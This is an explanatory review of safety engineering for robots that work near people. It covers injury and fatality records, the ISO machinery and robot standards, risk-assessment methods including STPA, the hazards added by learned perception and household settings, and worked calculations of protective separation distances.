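# Safety and Assurance of Robots Working Near People: From Classical Standards to Learned Components

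## How robots injure people and how safety engineering responds

Robot safety is the part of machinery safety that deals with robots able to reach people. An industrial robot has one or more programmable arms, with motors strong enough to injure anyone in its path. The first one in a car plant started work in 1961, removing parts from a die-casting machine (Layne, 2023, *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). The traditional robots that followed mostly ran in cages or cells away from people. But some arms now hand parts to workers across an open bench, and mobile robots share warehouse aisles with pedestrians. Software trained on data has also begun to handle some of the robots' perception and decisions. Engineers therefore have to make these robots safe and also produce evidence that they are, which is called assurance.

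### Who gets hurt, and doing what

The first robot death in the United States occurred on 25 January 1979 at a Ford plant in Michigan. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, the automated inventory system had a fault, so Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into the storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, which was still running, struck Williams from behind. Half an hour passed before anyone found the body. In Japan in 1981, the maintenance worker Kenji Urada jumped over a safety fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power, and then accidentally set the robot moving. Urada's colleagues did not know how to switch it off. In 1984, a US die-casting operator who had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back of the robot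 pinned the operator against a steel safety pole, according to *Robotics*, a page from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

Each of them had gone in to fetch, fix or clean something while the robot still had power, and later records show a similar pattern. Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries for 1992–2017 and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. Thirty-five of the dead were men, and 32 worked in manufacturing. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary. In 32 cases the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Twenty-four of the narratives mention maintenance. Of the 17 that describe the task, 12 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These tasks can be short, and a proper shutdown may well take longer.

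OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors, describes an accident in which no component had to fail. A service worker wiped clean the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the cell was in automatic mode. This restored the signal, the program resumed, and the robot struck the worker. Lockout, which means isolating the power and padlocking it off so that nobody can restore it, would have prevented the accident.

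Non-fatal injuries vary considerably with the kind of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015–2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of these accidents, which caused 66 injuries, most of them amputated fingers or broken bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents, which injured 27 people, mostly breaking their legs and feet. An arm on a mobile base can presumably cause both kinds of injury.

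Korean records give the clearest breakdown by task. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, classified 369 accidents from 2009–2019. In 52% the robot caught or crushed part of the body, and another 36% were collisions. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and installation or preparation for 11%. The remaining 46% happened during operation, but mostly during abnormal work, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Undisturbed production probably accounted for a small share of the accidents.

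Lee and colleagues also identified unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the 369 accidents, though equipment design can contribute to such accidents too. For example, a worker who reaches into a running cell to free a jam has behaved unsafely, but the cell's design also allowed it to jam and to keep running with a hand inside.

*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), a study led from NIOSH, covers the largest set of records, with 1,076 claims, and the mildest injuries overall. About 85% of the claims were medical-only, meaning that the worker needed treatment but missed no more than seven days of work. The other 15% made up 91% of the $8.3 million in costs, and six claims for permanent total disability made up about half of the total. Three quarters of the claimants were men, and three quarters of the claims came from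 manufacturing. Welders and similar trades were the largest occupational group. Temporary work agencies accounted for 114 claims, 98 of which involved people working in manufacturing settings.

Fixed robots were involved in 87% of the Ohio claims and mobile robots in 6%. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, overexertion (such as straining a back while lifting robot components) caused 21%, and falls, slips and trips caused 11%. A "robot-related" claim therefore need not involve a moving robot, and in 202 of the claims the robot had no power.

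### How far the numbers go

Ohio's annual claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and lost-time claims by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. This is possible, but the study could not calculate injury rates because it lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Claims would also fall if the insured workforce shrank or large employers moved to self-insurance, and the series ends in 2020, the first pandemic year. Deaths hardly changed in Layne's data, staying at seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Over roughly the same span, yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so deaths per robot may have fallen. The proper denominator would be the hours that people spend within a robot's reach, but nobody has that figure.

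Counts of robot injuries also leave out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduces work injuries of all kinds by 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. That figure covers whole workplaces, so it is of little use for judging the risk to a person standing next to a robot arm.

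The US injury classification had no code for robots, so both NIOSH studies searched short narratives for keywords. Layne's list included "robot", "cobot" and "laser guided" but left out "manipulator" and "effector", and Layne expects an undercount. The Ohio team used a wider list, got 2,399 hits and kept 1,076 after three reviewers had read each one. Hackaday gives at least 61 US deaths for 1992–2015, more than the 41 Layne found over a longer period. Layne's count is the one with a documented method, though it is a minimum. Counts of details mentioned in the narratives are also minimums. The share of deaths with narratives that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of Layne's period to 73% in the second, but fuller narratives could explain much of that rise.

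The most misleading number is the 75.7% of Ohio claims labeled "collaborative". It probably measures how often a person was working with or at a robot when the injury happened, not how often the robot was designed to share space with people. The reviewers worked from narratives of one to three sentences, and their only other choices were "autonomous/automatic" and "undetermined". They applied the label to applications "such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection, and welding", all of which caged robots routinely do. Only 336 claims involved a robot that the reviewers could identify as uncaged. Even if all of these were labeled "collaborative", in the remaining 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims the robot was caged or the reviewers could not tell.

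### Hazard, risk and safety function

Other sources use terms just as loosely. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* classes powered exoskeletons and mobile robots as "collaborative robots". Safety engineering needs more precise terms, and an example helps to define them. Suppose an arm hands parts to a worker at a bench. It has 20 kg of moving mass, a payload of 5 kg and a top speed of 1.0 m/s.

A **hazard** is a possible source of harm, such as the moving arm, a hot part in the gripper, or the narrowing gap between gripper and bench. **Risk** combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. The same hazard can pose different risks: an arm moving at a given speed is a smaller risk to a forearm that can swing away than to a hand lying flat on the bench. Payloads also matter. In Part 2 of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, the international standards body ISO (2025) contrasts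 a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. Designers try to remove a hazard first, guard against it second, and rely on warnings and training last.

A **safety function** is a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk, such as stopping the arm when a person enters its workspace. A speed setting in the robot's program is not a safety function, even if the arm never exceeds it in practice. OSHA advises in its manual that where safety depends on a speed, a safety function should monitor that the robot stays below it. A **protective stop** is a stop that a protective device triggers automatically. An emergency stop needs someone nearby who sees the danger and knows the controls. Urada's colleagues were nearby and saw the danger, but they did not know the controls.

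In a **collaborative application**, people may enter the robot's working space while it operates. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, as quoted by the component maker IDEC, requires at least one task in which robot and operator are "within the same safeguarded space". ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. For example, the handover arm may be fit to work beside someone when it has a rounded gripper and carries a plastic part, but the same arm holding a blade is a different application. The usual techniques are speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the arm before a person can reach it, and power and force limiting, which permits contact but limits its force and pressure.

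### From sensor to motor

The robot turns sensor readings into motion in several steps. Encoders measure the arm's joint angles, and a camera covers the bench. Perception software uses these readings to estimate where the part and the worker's hand are. A planner chooses the next action and computes a path, with a speed for each point. The motion controller converts the path into target joint angles, compares them with the encoder readings many times a second, and adjusts the motor currents to reduce the difference.

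In a classical cell, a programmer sets most of the robot's motion in advance. The programmer uses a teach pendant, a portable control device, to record positions while the arm moves at no more than 250 mm/s. In production, the arm replays them at full speed. OSHA describes such motion as predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same, though rarely used branches of a program can still surprise people.

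A second path, which engineers call the safety-related parts of the control system, runs beside the first. OSHA notes that these parts must meet stricter requirements for design, implementation and testing. ISO 13849 grades their reliability in performance levels from a to e. On the handover arm, a laser scanner might detect someone approaching the bench and signal a safety controller, which stops the arm whatever the planner has commanded. The controller can cut power to the motors or, for a quicker restart, leave the power on and monitor that the arm stays still.

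A **learned component** is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. It can replace almost any step ahead of the drives. One neural network may find the part or the worker in the image, another may choose the grasp, and a third may issue the joint targets. A **vision-language-action model** replaces the most steps, turning camera images and an instruction such as "pass me the small bracket" directly into robot motions. An engineer may then have no separate estimate of the worker's position to inspect. The inner motor loops, drives and brakes can stay conventional.

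The evidence a learned component needs depends on its role in the system. If a learned person detector only helps the planner route the arm around the worker and it misses someone, the arm takes a bad path, but the scanner still stops it. If the detector replaces the scanner as the trigger for the protective stop, it becomes part of a safety function and needs the evidence required of one, because the arm will not stop for a person the detector misses.

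Learned planning can also make a robot's movements harder for workers to anticipate. OSHA calls over-familiarity the most common problem among human errors in integration and programming, with people who know an application well putting themselves in hazardous positions. A worker who has watched a replayed program for a month has some grounds for expecting the next cycle to look like the last, but those grounds are weaker when the motion depends on camera input.

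### The standards

Machinery standards come in three layers. ISO 12100, in the top layer, sets out general principles for every machine and, according to the German standards institute DIN, serves as the basis for the more specific standards. Type-B standards treat one aspect of safety across many machines, such as the reliability of control systems. Type-C standards treat one kind of machine and take precedence where they differ from the upper layers. The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010, and a revision is under way. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026) lists a draft that was open for public comment until 14 September 2026. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, so it falls somewhat outside these layers.

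| Standard | Subject | Where it meets the handover arm |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment and risk reduction for all machinery | Finding and judging the hazards at the bench |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of control systems | Reliability of the protective stop |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electronic and programmable systems | Electronics inside the safety controller |
| ISO 10218-1 | The industrial robot itself | The arm as its maker sells it |
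| ISO 10218-2 | The robot application and cell | Arm, gripper, part, program and bench together |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | A driving base under the arm |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | A version that assists someone at home |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Robots that need active control to stay upright | A legged or balancing base |

The lower rows are needed because ISO 10218 has a limited scope. Part 2 covers workplaces where the operators are working adults, and it excludes consumer products, medical uses and service robots that the public can approach. It also excludes the hazards created by the movement of a mobile platform that carries an arm. If the handover arm is mounted on a mobile base, a second standard therefore applies to the driving, while ISO 10218 still applies to the arm's own work.

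ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Both now include the requirements for collaborative applications that were previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) also added cybersecurity requirements to Part 1 and two robot classes that determine the functional safety requirements. The table of contents of Part 1 has no heading for machine learning.

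## Assessing the risks of a robot application

ISO 12100 sets out one procedure for assessing the risks of any machine. The designer sets the limits of the machine and its use, lists the tasks and hazards, estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, judges whether the risk is acceptable, and reduces it if not. The designer then repeats the steps, because a measure against one hazard can create another. *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery* (Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues, 2018) describes this sequence for the 2010 edition, and the second draft of a new edition (ISO, 2025) kept it. National bodies rejected that draft, but the two objections still open in April 2026 concerned guards for transmission parts and the term "tolerable risk", not the order of the steps.

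### What belongs to the application

The maker of a robot arm does not know what the arm will hold, so the arm's data sheet cannot capture the risk of a particular application. According to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025), a robot application includes the tool at the end of the arm, the workpiece, the task program and the intended use. All of these affect the risk. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a lightweight arm with sharp tools such as knives and screwdrivers and ran it into soft materials such as lamb tissue. Without collision detection, the tools cut and punctured deeply. With force detection and an automatic stop, the researchers saw no injuries, but they still required tools without sharp edges for safe use.

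The assessment therefore falls to whoever puts the parts together. Many employers buy an arm and a gripper and do the integration themselves. Nelson Shea warns that these employers may not realise Part 2 of ISO 10218 applies to them.

### Limits and tasks

For the handover arm, the use limits might restrict it to passing rigid, blunt parts of up to 5 kg to one trained adult standing at the bench. The assessor also has to consider cleaners, visitors and people from the next workstation. Space limits cover the arm's full reach and the room people need to operate and maintain it, and time limits cover factors such as the life of the gripper pads. For machines that use machine learning, ISO proposed adding limits on the AI, such as the type of data used to train it.

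The use limits include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO's examples include taking the path of least resistance and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running. The assessment does not cover behaviour that nobody could readily predict.

The assessor next lists the tasks people will perform. ISO names 15 that the list must include, and only four of them (starting, feeding, unloading and stopping the machine) are ordinary production. The others include teaching, tool changes, cleaning, recovery from a jam and restarting after an unscheduled stop. This broad coverage matches the injury records, in which people were often hurt while fixing or clearing something. For each task, the assessor writes down who is exposed and how the harm would happen, in enough detail to help identify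 what to change. For example, "fingers crushed between gripper and bench while taking a part" is more useful than "crushing".

### Four hazards of the handover arm

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), a reprint of ISO's practical guidance from 2012, offers several scoring methods. The simplest is a matrix:

| Likelihood of harm | Catastrophic | Serious | Moderate | Minor |
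|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | High | High | High | Medium |
| Likely | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Unlikely | Medium | Medium | Low | Negligible |
| Remote | Low | Low | Negligible | Negligible |

A catastrophic injury kills or permanently disables. After a serious injury, the person can eventually return to work. A moderate injury needs more than first aid, but the person can return to the same job. "Likely" means only that the harm can occur. Assessors usually score the worst injury that could realistically happen, because almost any cut could in theory kill through infection, and scoring the worst theoretical outcome would make every hazard catastrophic.

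An assessor might score four hazards of the handover arm like this, before anyone has added protection:

| Task and event | Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Design change | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover: the arm lowers a part and traps the worker's hand against the bench | Serious | Likely | High | Hand over well above the bench | Limit the contact force |
| Handover: the part slips and lands on the worker's foot | Moderate | Unlikely | Low | Gripper that closes by spring and holds without power | Sensor that checks the grip before lifting |
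| Clearing a jam: the worker frees a stuck part, a sensor clears, and the arm resumes its cycle | Serious | Likely | High | Feed that jams less, with a clearing point out of the arm's reach | Protective stop, with a restart button out of the arm's reach |
| Foreseeable misuse: the worker leans across to take the next part early, and the arm strikes the worker's head | Serious | Unlikely | Medium | Move the parts tray out of the worker's reach | Scanner that stops the arm when someone leans in |

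The safeguards in the first and last rows need calculations of force and distance before anyone can rely on them.

To decide which risks are acceptable, the assessor has to consider the law, technical limits and cost as well as the matrix. In the revision of ISO 12100, ISO proposed to define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values and at least the legal requirements. But EU machinery law does not recognise the term and refers to "residual risk", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision, Evolution, and Conflict with Regulation* (2026) describes the French objection that manufacturers could read the draft's flowchart as permission to accept risks they could have reduced. The third draft, of August 2026, kept the flowchart unchanged, according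 to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*.

The misuse in the table, for example, carries a medium risk, and moving the tray costs little. A designer who reads the draft loosely could call that risk tolerable and stop there, but the French view requires moving the tray. The two views may differ less in practice, since a note in ISO's draft places tolerable risk roughly where further feasible measures would no longer reduce the risk significantly.

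### Design first, instructions last

Designers have to reduce risk in a fixed order. They start with inherently safe design, which means changing the machine itself to remove or reduce a hazard. Where that is not enough, they add guards and protective devices, such as fences, light curtains and scanners. Information for use comes last and covers instructions, warnings, training and recommended protective equipment.

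Only a design change can remove a hazard. ISO adds that design measures tend to stay effective, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions. According to Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, guards and sensors also leave the severity of an injury almost unchanged, because they work by keeping people away or stopping the machine in time. If the scanner at the bench fails, the arm hits as hard as it would have without one, but a lighter arm with weaker motors would hit less hard.

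People also have reasons to defeat safeguards. A scanner that stops the arm whenever a colleague walks past slows production, and someone will eventually want to switch it off. Moving the tray avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a device that someone could switch off.

In practice, assessors sometimes go straight to the last step. Lee and colleagues examined a risk assessment for a line making smartphone camera modules, where people worked within 2 m of a robot with no barrier. It listed 27 hazards, 20 of which needed immediate measures, and Lee and colleagues give proper protective equipment as an example of such a measure. The operators already wore helmets, goggles and earplugs, none of which would protect a trapped hand.

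Once the measures are in place, the assessor scores everything again. Raising the handover point may reduce the first risk to low, but it also brings the part closer to the worker's face, a new hazard that must be added to the table. The protective stop can make the second hazard worse if it cuts the power to a gripper that needs power to hold, because every stop then drops the part. The likelihood rises from "unlikely" to "likely" and the risk from low to medium, which is a good reason to choose the spring-closed gripper.

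### Why two assessors disagree

Two competent assessors can score the risk from the jam very differently. One pictures an experienced worker who knows that the arm restarts by itself. This assessor expects a cut that needs stitches at worst, and rates the harm as moderate and unlikely, so the risk is low. The other pictures an agency worker in their first week getting a finger crushed, and rates the harm as serious and likely, so the risk is high.

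More precise categories remove some of this disagreement. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance also contains a risk graph, a decision tree with a branch for each element of risk. It counts harm as avoidable if, among other conditions, the parts move slower than 0.25 m/s, so harm from an arm moving at 1.0 m/s would apparently not count as avoidable. The two assessors would still have to agree on which worker they mean, because the graph rates the probability of a mistake as medium for a trained worker with more than six months at the station and high for an untrained newcomer.

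The choice of risk estimation tool also affects the result. *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery* (Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah, 2012) applied the tools to 20 hazardous situations and expressed each result as a percentage of the tool's top level. One situation, apparently a robot striking a worker who is changing a tool on a lathe, scored 25% with a risk estimation tool from a safety book and 80% with one from a US military guide. Converting the results to percentages exaggerates some differences, since a tool with only two levels cannot give less than 50%. But 25% was the lowest of four levels and 80% the second highest of five, so these two tools do disagree. Two teams of researchers scored every situation and settled their few differences by discussion, so the assessors are unlikely to have caused the disagreement.

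Other studies compared estimates made by different people. Gauthier and colleagues also report that in training sessions in Quebec, different groups estimated different risks for the same tasks on the same machine. *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment* measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was below 0.6 in most cases, both between analysts and for the same analyst on two occasions. In the 2018 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues looked for the causes of such differences by having 25 practitioners rate four situations on 11 scales, some of which had known defects such as vague wording or gaps between levels. Some defects mattered more than others, and the probability of harm seemed to cause a separate problem. This is plausible because assessors can picture an injury such as a crushed finger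 but rarely have data on how often it happens.

The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance accepts that teams will score risks differently and says the benefit comes from following a disciplined process, not from precise results. That is a fair defence when the score only ranks hazards for attention. It is weaker when the estimate helps decide how reliable a protective stop must be, because an assessor who scores the risk too low will then specify a less reliable stop. Assessors can at least record which worker, injury and speed they had in mind, so that a colleague can challenge the assumption behind a score.

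A risk assessment scores only the hazards that someone has listed. Lee and colleagues examined three real robot assessments, with 27, 10 and 33 entries, and found that none covered the operators' personal factors. In their own earlier analysis of Korean accidents, psychological or personal traits were among the causes in two thirds of cases.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Listing hazards by task is quick, and anyone who knows the job can contribute. It works well for hazards like the jam, but less well for harm caused by interactions between parts that all work as designed.

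System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a model of who or what controls what. At the bench, the worker signals to the arm, the planner sends motions to the controller, the controller commands the gripper, and sensors provide feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

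Failing to command the gripper to open is dangerous if the worker is already pulling on the part, and giving the command is dangerous if nobody is holding the part. The analyst then looks for ways each error could happen. For example, the gripper might be programmed to open when a force sensor registers a pull, because a pull normally means that the worker has the part. If the part catches on the edge of the bench, the sensor correctly registers a pull, the gripper opens as programmed, and the 5 kg part falls on the worker's foot. An analyst who only asks how each component might fail could easily miss this, since none of them has failed. The remedy is to require a second sign, such as a hand detected on the part, before the gripper opens.

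Hamrikova and colleagues summarise several studies that found STPA suitable for collaborative robots, particularly for capturing how people and robots interact. The studies are evidence that analysts can use the method, but not that it finds more hazards than a careful task list. STPA also takes more preparation, and analysts have to update the control model whenever the control scheme changes. For the bench, it probably makes sense to list the tasks first and then apply STPA to the few commands that can hurt someone. STPA becomes more useful when a component is learned, because a learned person detector can miss someone even when nothing has broken.

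### The lamp, the cord and the pitcher

Both methods depend on an analyst thinking of the situation beforehand. Hamrikova and colleagues quote a passage in which ISO 10218 states that nobody can list every significant hazard of robot applications in general. An integrator can still write a usable list for one bench, but doing so for a home is harder.

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot may have handled lamps and glassware many times. Its arm hits nothing along its path, but the cord drags the pitcher to the floor. A hazard list could include both the lamp and the pitcher and still miss the cord between them. A home with 100 movable objects has 4,950 pairs, and the two objects in a pair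 can be tied together, stacked or leaning on each other.

The broken pitcher would not count as harm under ISO 12100, which excludes damage to property and injury to pets, but an injury to a person who stepped on the glass would. Tsai and colleagues include harm to people, animals, property and the robot itself. They argue that protection can fail in three ways: the robot misinterprets the context, fails to retain relevant history, or no longer has a safe way to stop or recover.

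The lamp example is a failure of context. Tsai and colleagues want a robot that cannot see where the cord runs to look from another angle or ask, instead of assuming that the way is clear. They cite 30 trials on a four-legged robot of CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing a boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. This supports their emphasis on interpretation, although 30 trials of one system are limited evidence. Guardrails against semantic hazards (those that depend on what things are or mean) address part of this problem.

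For history, Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that is interrupted while rinsing a cloth it used to wipe up paint. Later, someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task log may even list it as cleaned. They would keep the cloth off limits until the robot has fresh evidence about that particular cloth. A table organised by task can easily miss this kind of hazard, because it arises in one task and causes damage in another. The same thing can happen at the bench, when a gripper still hot from holding one part hands over a cold one.

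As evidence on recovery, Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop has to begin earlier, so the robot must identify what it is carrying before anyone steps in front of it. Tsai and colleagues would also count it as a success for safety when a robot safely abandons a task, for example by setting down a hot drink it cannot deliver.

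This is a position paper with no new experiments, and its household scenes are hypothetical. They show that a hazard list can be incomplete, but not how often cases like the lamp would occur in real homes.

Limiting what the robot may do could make the list finite again. Tsai and colleagues accept that a narrower deployment can rule out conditions a robot cannot handle. At the bench, the employer sets such limits by choosing the parts, fixing the tray in place and training the worker. A home robot could have similar limits, but a list of permitted objects would not be enough, since the lamp and the pitcher might both be on it. The limits would also have to cover how objects are connected, for instance by allowing the robot to move only things that stand free of everything else. The robot would then have to check this reliably every time, so it would still face the problem of seeing the cord.

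Stating a robot's limits only in the manual will not stop people from asking it to exceed them. If a robot accepts spoken requests, someone asking it to move a lamp is readily predictable, even if the manual excludes that task. This makes the request foreseeable misuse under ISO's definition, and the designer has to deal with it. The robot must either be unable to move the lamp or recognise that the request is outside its limits and refuse.

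The list of possible injuries and losses is much shorter than the list of ways they can happen. "Something heavy or breakable falls" covers the pitcher even if nobody thought of the cord. STPA also starts from the losses to prevent, and Tsai and colleagues likewise want designers to specify the physical outcome to protect. An assessor can write such a list for a home, but the robot has to predict which of its movements would cause one of those outcomes, and nobody can check that prediction in advance for every room. The assessor can check most of what matters before delivery if the robot only carries a lidded box between two fixed points, but a robot sold to tidy any room has to make many of those judgements itself.

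## Keeping a safe distance between robot and person

The traditional safeguard is a fence with an interlocked gate, where a switch stops the robot when someone opens the gate. The arm keeps moving for a moment after the switch trips, so the gate has to be far enough away that nobody can reach the arm before it stops. Some gates also stay locked until the robot has stopped. Fences suit a robot that works alone, but a worker who takes a part from the handover arm every minute would spend much of the shift opening and closing a gate.

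Light curtains and laser scanners detect people instead of physically blocking them. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams, and the robot stops when anything interrupts a beam. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area and measures the distance to whatever reflects it, so an integrator can set a protective field in almost any shape. In Tech Briefs' *How do collaborative robots spot human operators*, Joe Falco of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains that safety standards for collaborative robots leave the choice of sensor to the integrator. One NIST demonstration used laser scanners at ankle height.

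ISO 13855 covers how far from the hazard a safeguard has to be. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula for a fixed safeguard from the 2024 edition:

S = K × T + D + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from detection to the end of the dangerous motion. D is how far a body part can get past the safeguard before the safeguard responds, and Z allows for effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes. K is 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand and 1.6 m/s for a walking person. If 2.0 m/s gives a distance over 0.5 m, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the result must not drop below 0.5 m.

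If the handover arm takes 0.4 s to stop after someone breaks a light curtain, a person moving at 2.0 m/s covers 0.80 m in that time. The designer may therefore switch to 1.6 m/s, which gives 0.64 m. The curtain then has to be 0.64 m plus D and Z from the nearest point the arm can reach.

Someone who has walked through a light curtain can stand behind it undetected. Where this is possible, ISO (2024) requires further measures against an unexpected restart, and any reset button must be out of reach of anyone inside. A stop that clears only when someone presses such a button would probably have prevented the OSHA accident in which a worker wiped a reflector clean and the robot resumed its program.

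### Emergency stops, protective stops and stop categories

A robot manual, ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards such as a scanner that triggers a protective stop. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts both kinds of stop into three categories by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* and a support page from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, explain how the company uses them:

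| Category | Power | Motion | Use on this maker's arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path | Faults and exceeded safety limits |
| 1 | Cut once the arm stands still | Controlled stop along the programmed path | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Kept on | Controlled stop, then the arm holds its position | Protective stop triggered by a safeguard |

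A category 0 stop makes sense for a fault because it does not depend on a working controller, but the arm may swing slightly off its path, perhaps towards the person. A category 2 stop allows a quick restart and monitors the standstill, so it suits a bench where the worker triggers a stop at every handover. The integrator has to measure the stopping time for the category the cell uses, because the separation distance depends on it.

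### The separation formula

A fixed light curtain has to allow for the arm being anywhere in its range. Speed and separation monitoring uses the arm's actual position and speed, so people can come closer when the arm is slow or at the far side of the bench. The formula for the separation distance comes from ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, which is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The paper adds that the new edition ties the method more closely to reliability requirements for safety functions.

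The protective separation distance is the sum of five terms:

S = H + R + B + C + Z

For the handover arm, assume that the system reacts in 0.1 s and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.3 s. The person walks straight towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The last column adds 0.2 s of perception delay.

| Term | Calculation | Distance | With 0.2 s more delay |
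|---|---|---|---|
| H: the person's travel while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| R: the arm's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| B: the arm's braking distance | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C: intrusion, or how far a body part gets before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z: uncertainty in the positions of person and arm | assumed | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
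| **Total** | | **1.19 m** | **1.71 m** |

The braking term is divided by two because the arm's average speed while braking is half its starting speed. Before braking starts, the person and the arm close the gap at 2.6 m/s, so every extra 0.1 s of delay adds 26 cm to the required distance. A camera with a slow neural network could easily add back the distance that a faster robot controller had saved.

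Moving the arm more slowly shortens the safe distance. At 0.5 m/s, with the same braking force, the arm stops in 0.15 s and the total distance falls to 0.79 m. This is why the common three-zone arrangement in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) runs the robot at full speed while the person is far away, slows it when they come closer and stops it when they come closer still.

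The arm cannot put a part into a worker's hand under this rule alone, because anyone standing at the bench is closer than 0.79 m and the arm has to stand still. It could leave the part in a tray before the worker approaches, or hold it motionless while the worker takes it. Moving the last half metre with a hand nearby requires a limit on contact force instead of a minimum distance.

The two standards that govern these distances, ISO 13855 and ISO 10218-2, are not fully aligned. The new ISO 13855 appeared on 21 November 2024 and added distances for measurement tolerances, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025). It also renamed the intrusion distance "reaching distance" and introduced a dynamic separation distance for hazards that move. ISO 10218-2 followed three months later but cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date. Under ISO's rule for dated references, only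 the cited edition applies, so an integrator who follows the robot standard exactly still uses the older text. This matters less for speed and separation monitoring, because Annex L takes precedence as part of a type-C standard.

### Distances in practice

Published distances differ widely, mostly because their assumptions differ. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 m for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, before adding intrusion and the uncertainty of the person's position. The calculation allows 4 ms for reaction, 100 ms for stopping and 50 mm for the braking distance. The last two values are inconsistent, since an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms travels 250 mm. Using 250 mm raises the result to about 0.44 m. The 4 ms reaction time is also only two cycles of the robot's controller, which leaves no time for a sensor to detect anyone.

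*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a person moving at 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. The same assumption would cut the handover arm's distance from 1.19 m to 0.87 m. It may be realistic for someone already at the bench, but a colleague who walks up from the aisle can arrive at 1.6 m/s, the value the 2021 survey gives for use when nothing monitors the person's speed.

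Experiments with real people produced larger distances. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the robot slowed when the operator came within 1.58 m and stopped when the operator's head came within 0.85 m. The system tracked points on the operator's body and the robot's arm and monitored the distance between each pair. This restricted the robot less than a conventional stop zone around its base, presumably because that zone has to cover the arm's full reach even when the arm is folded.

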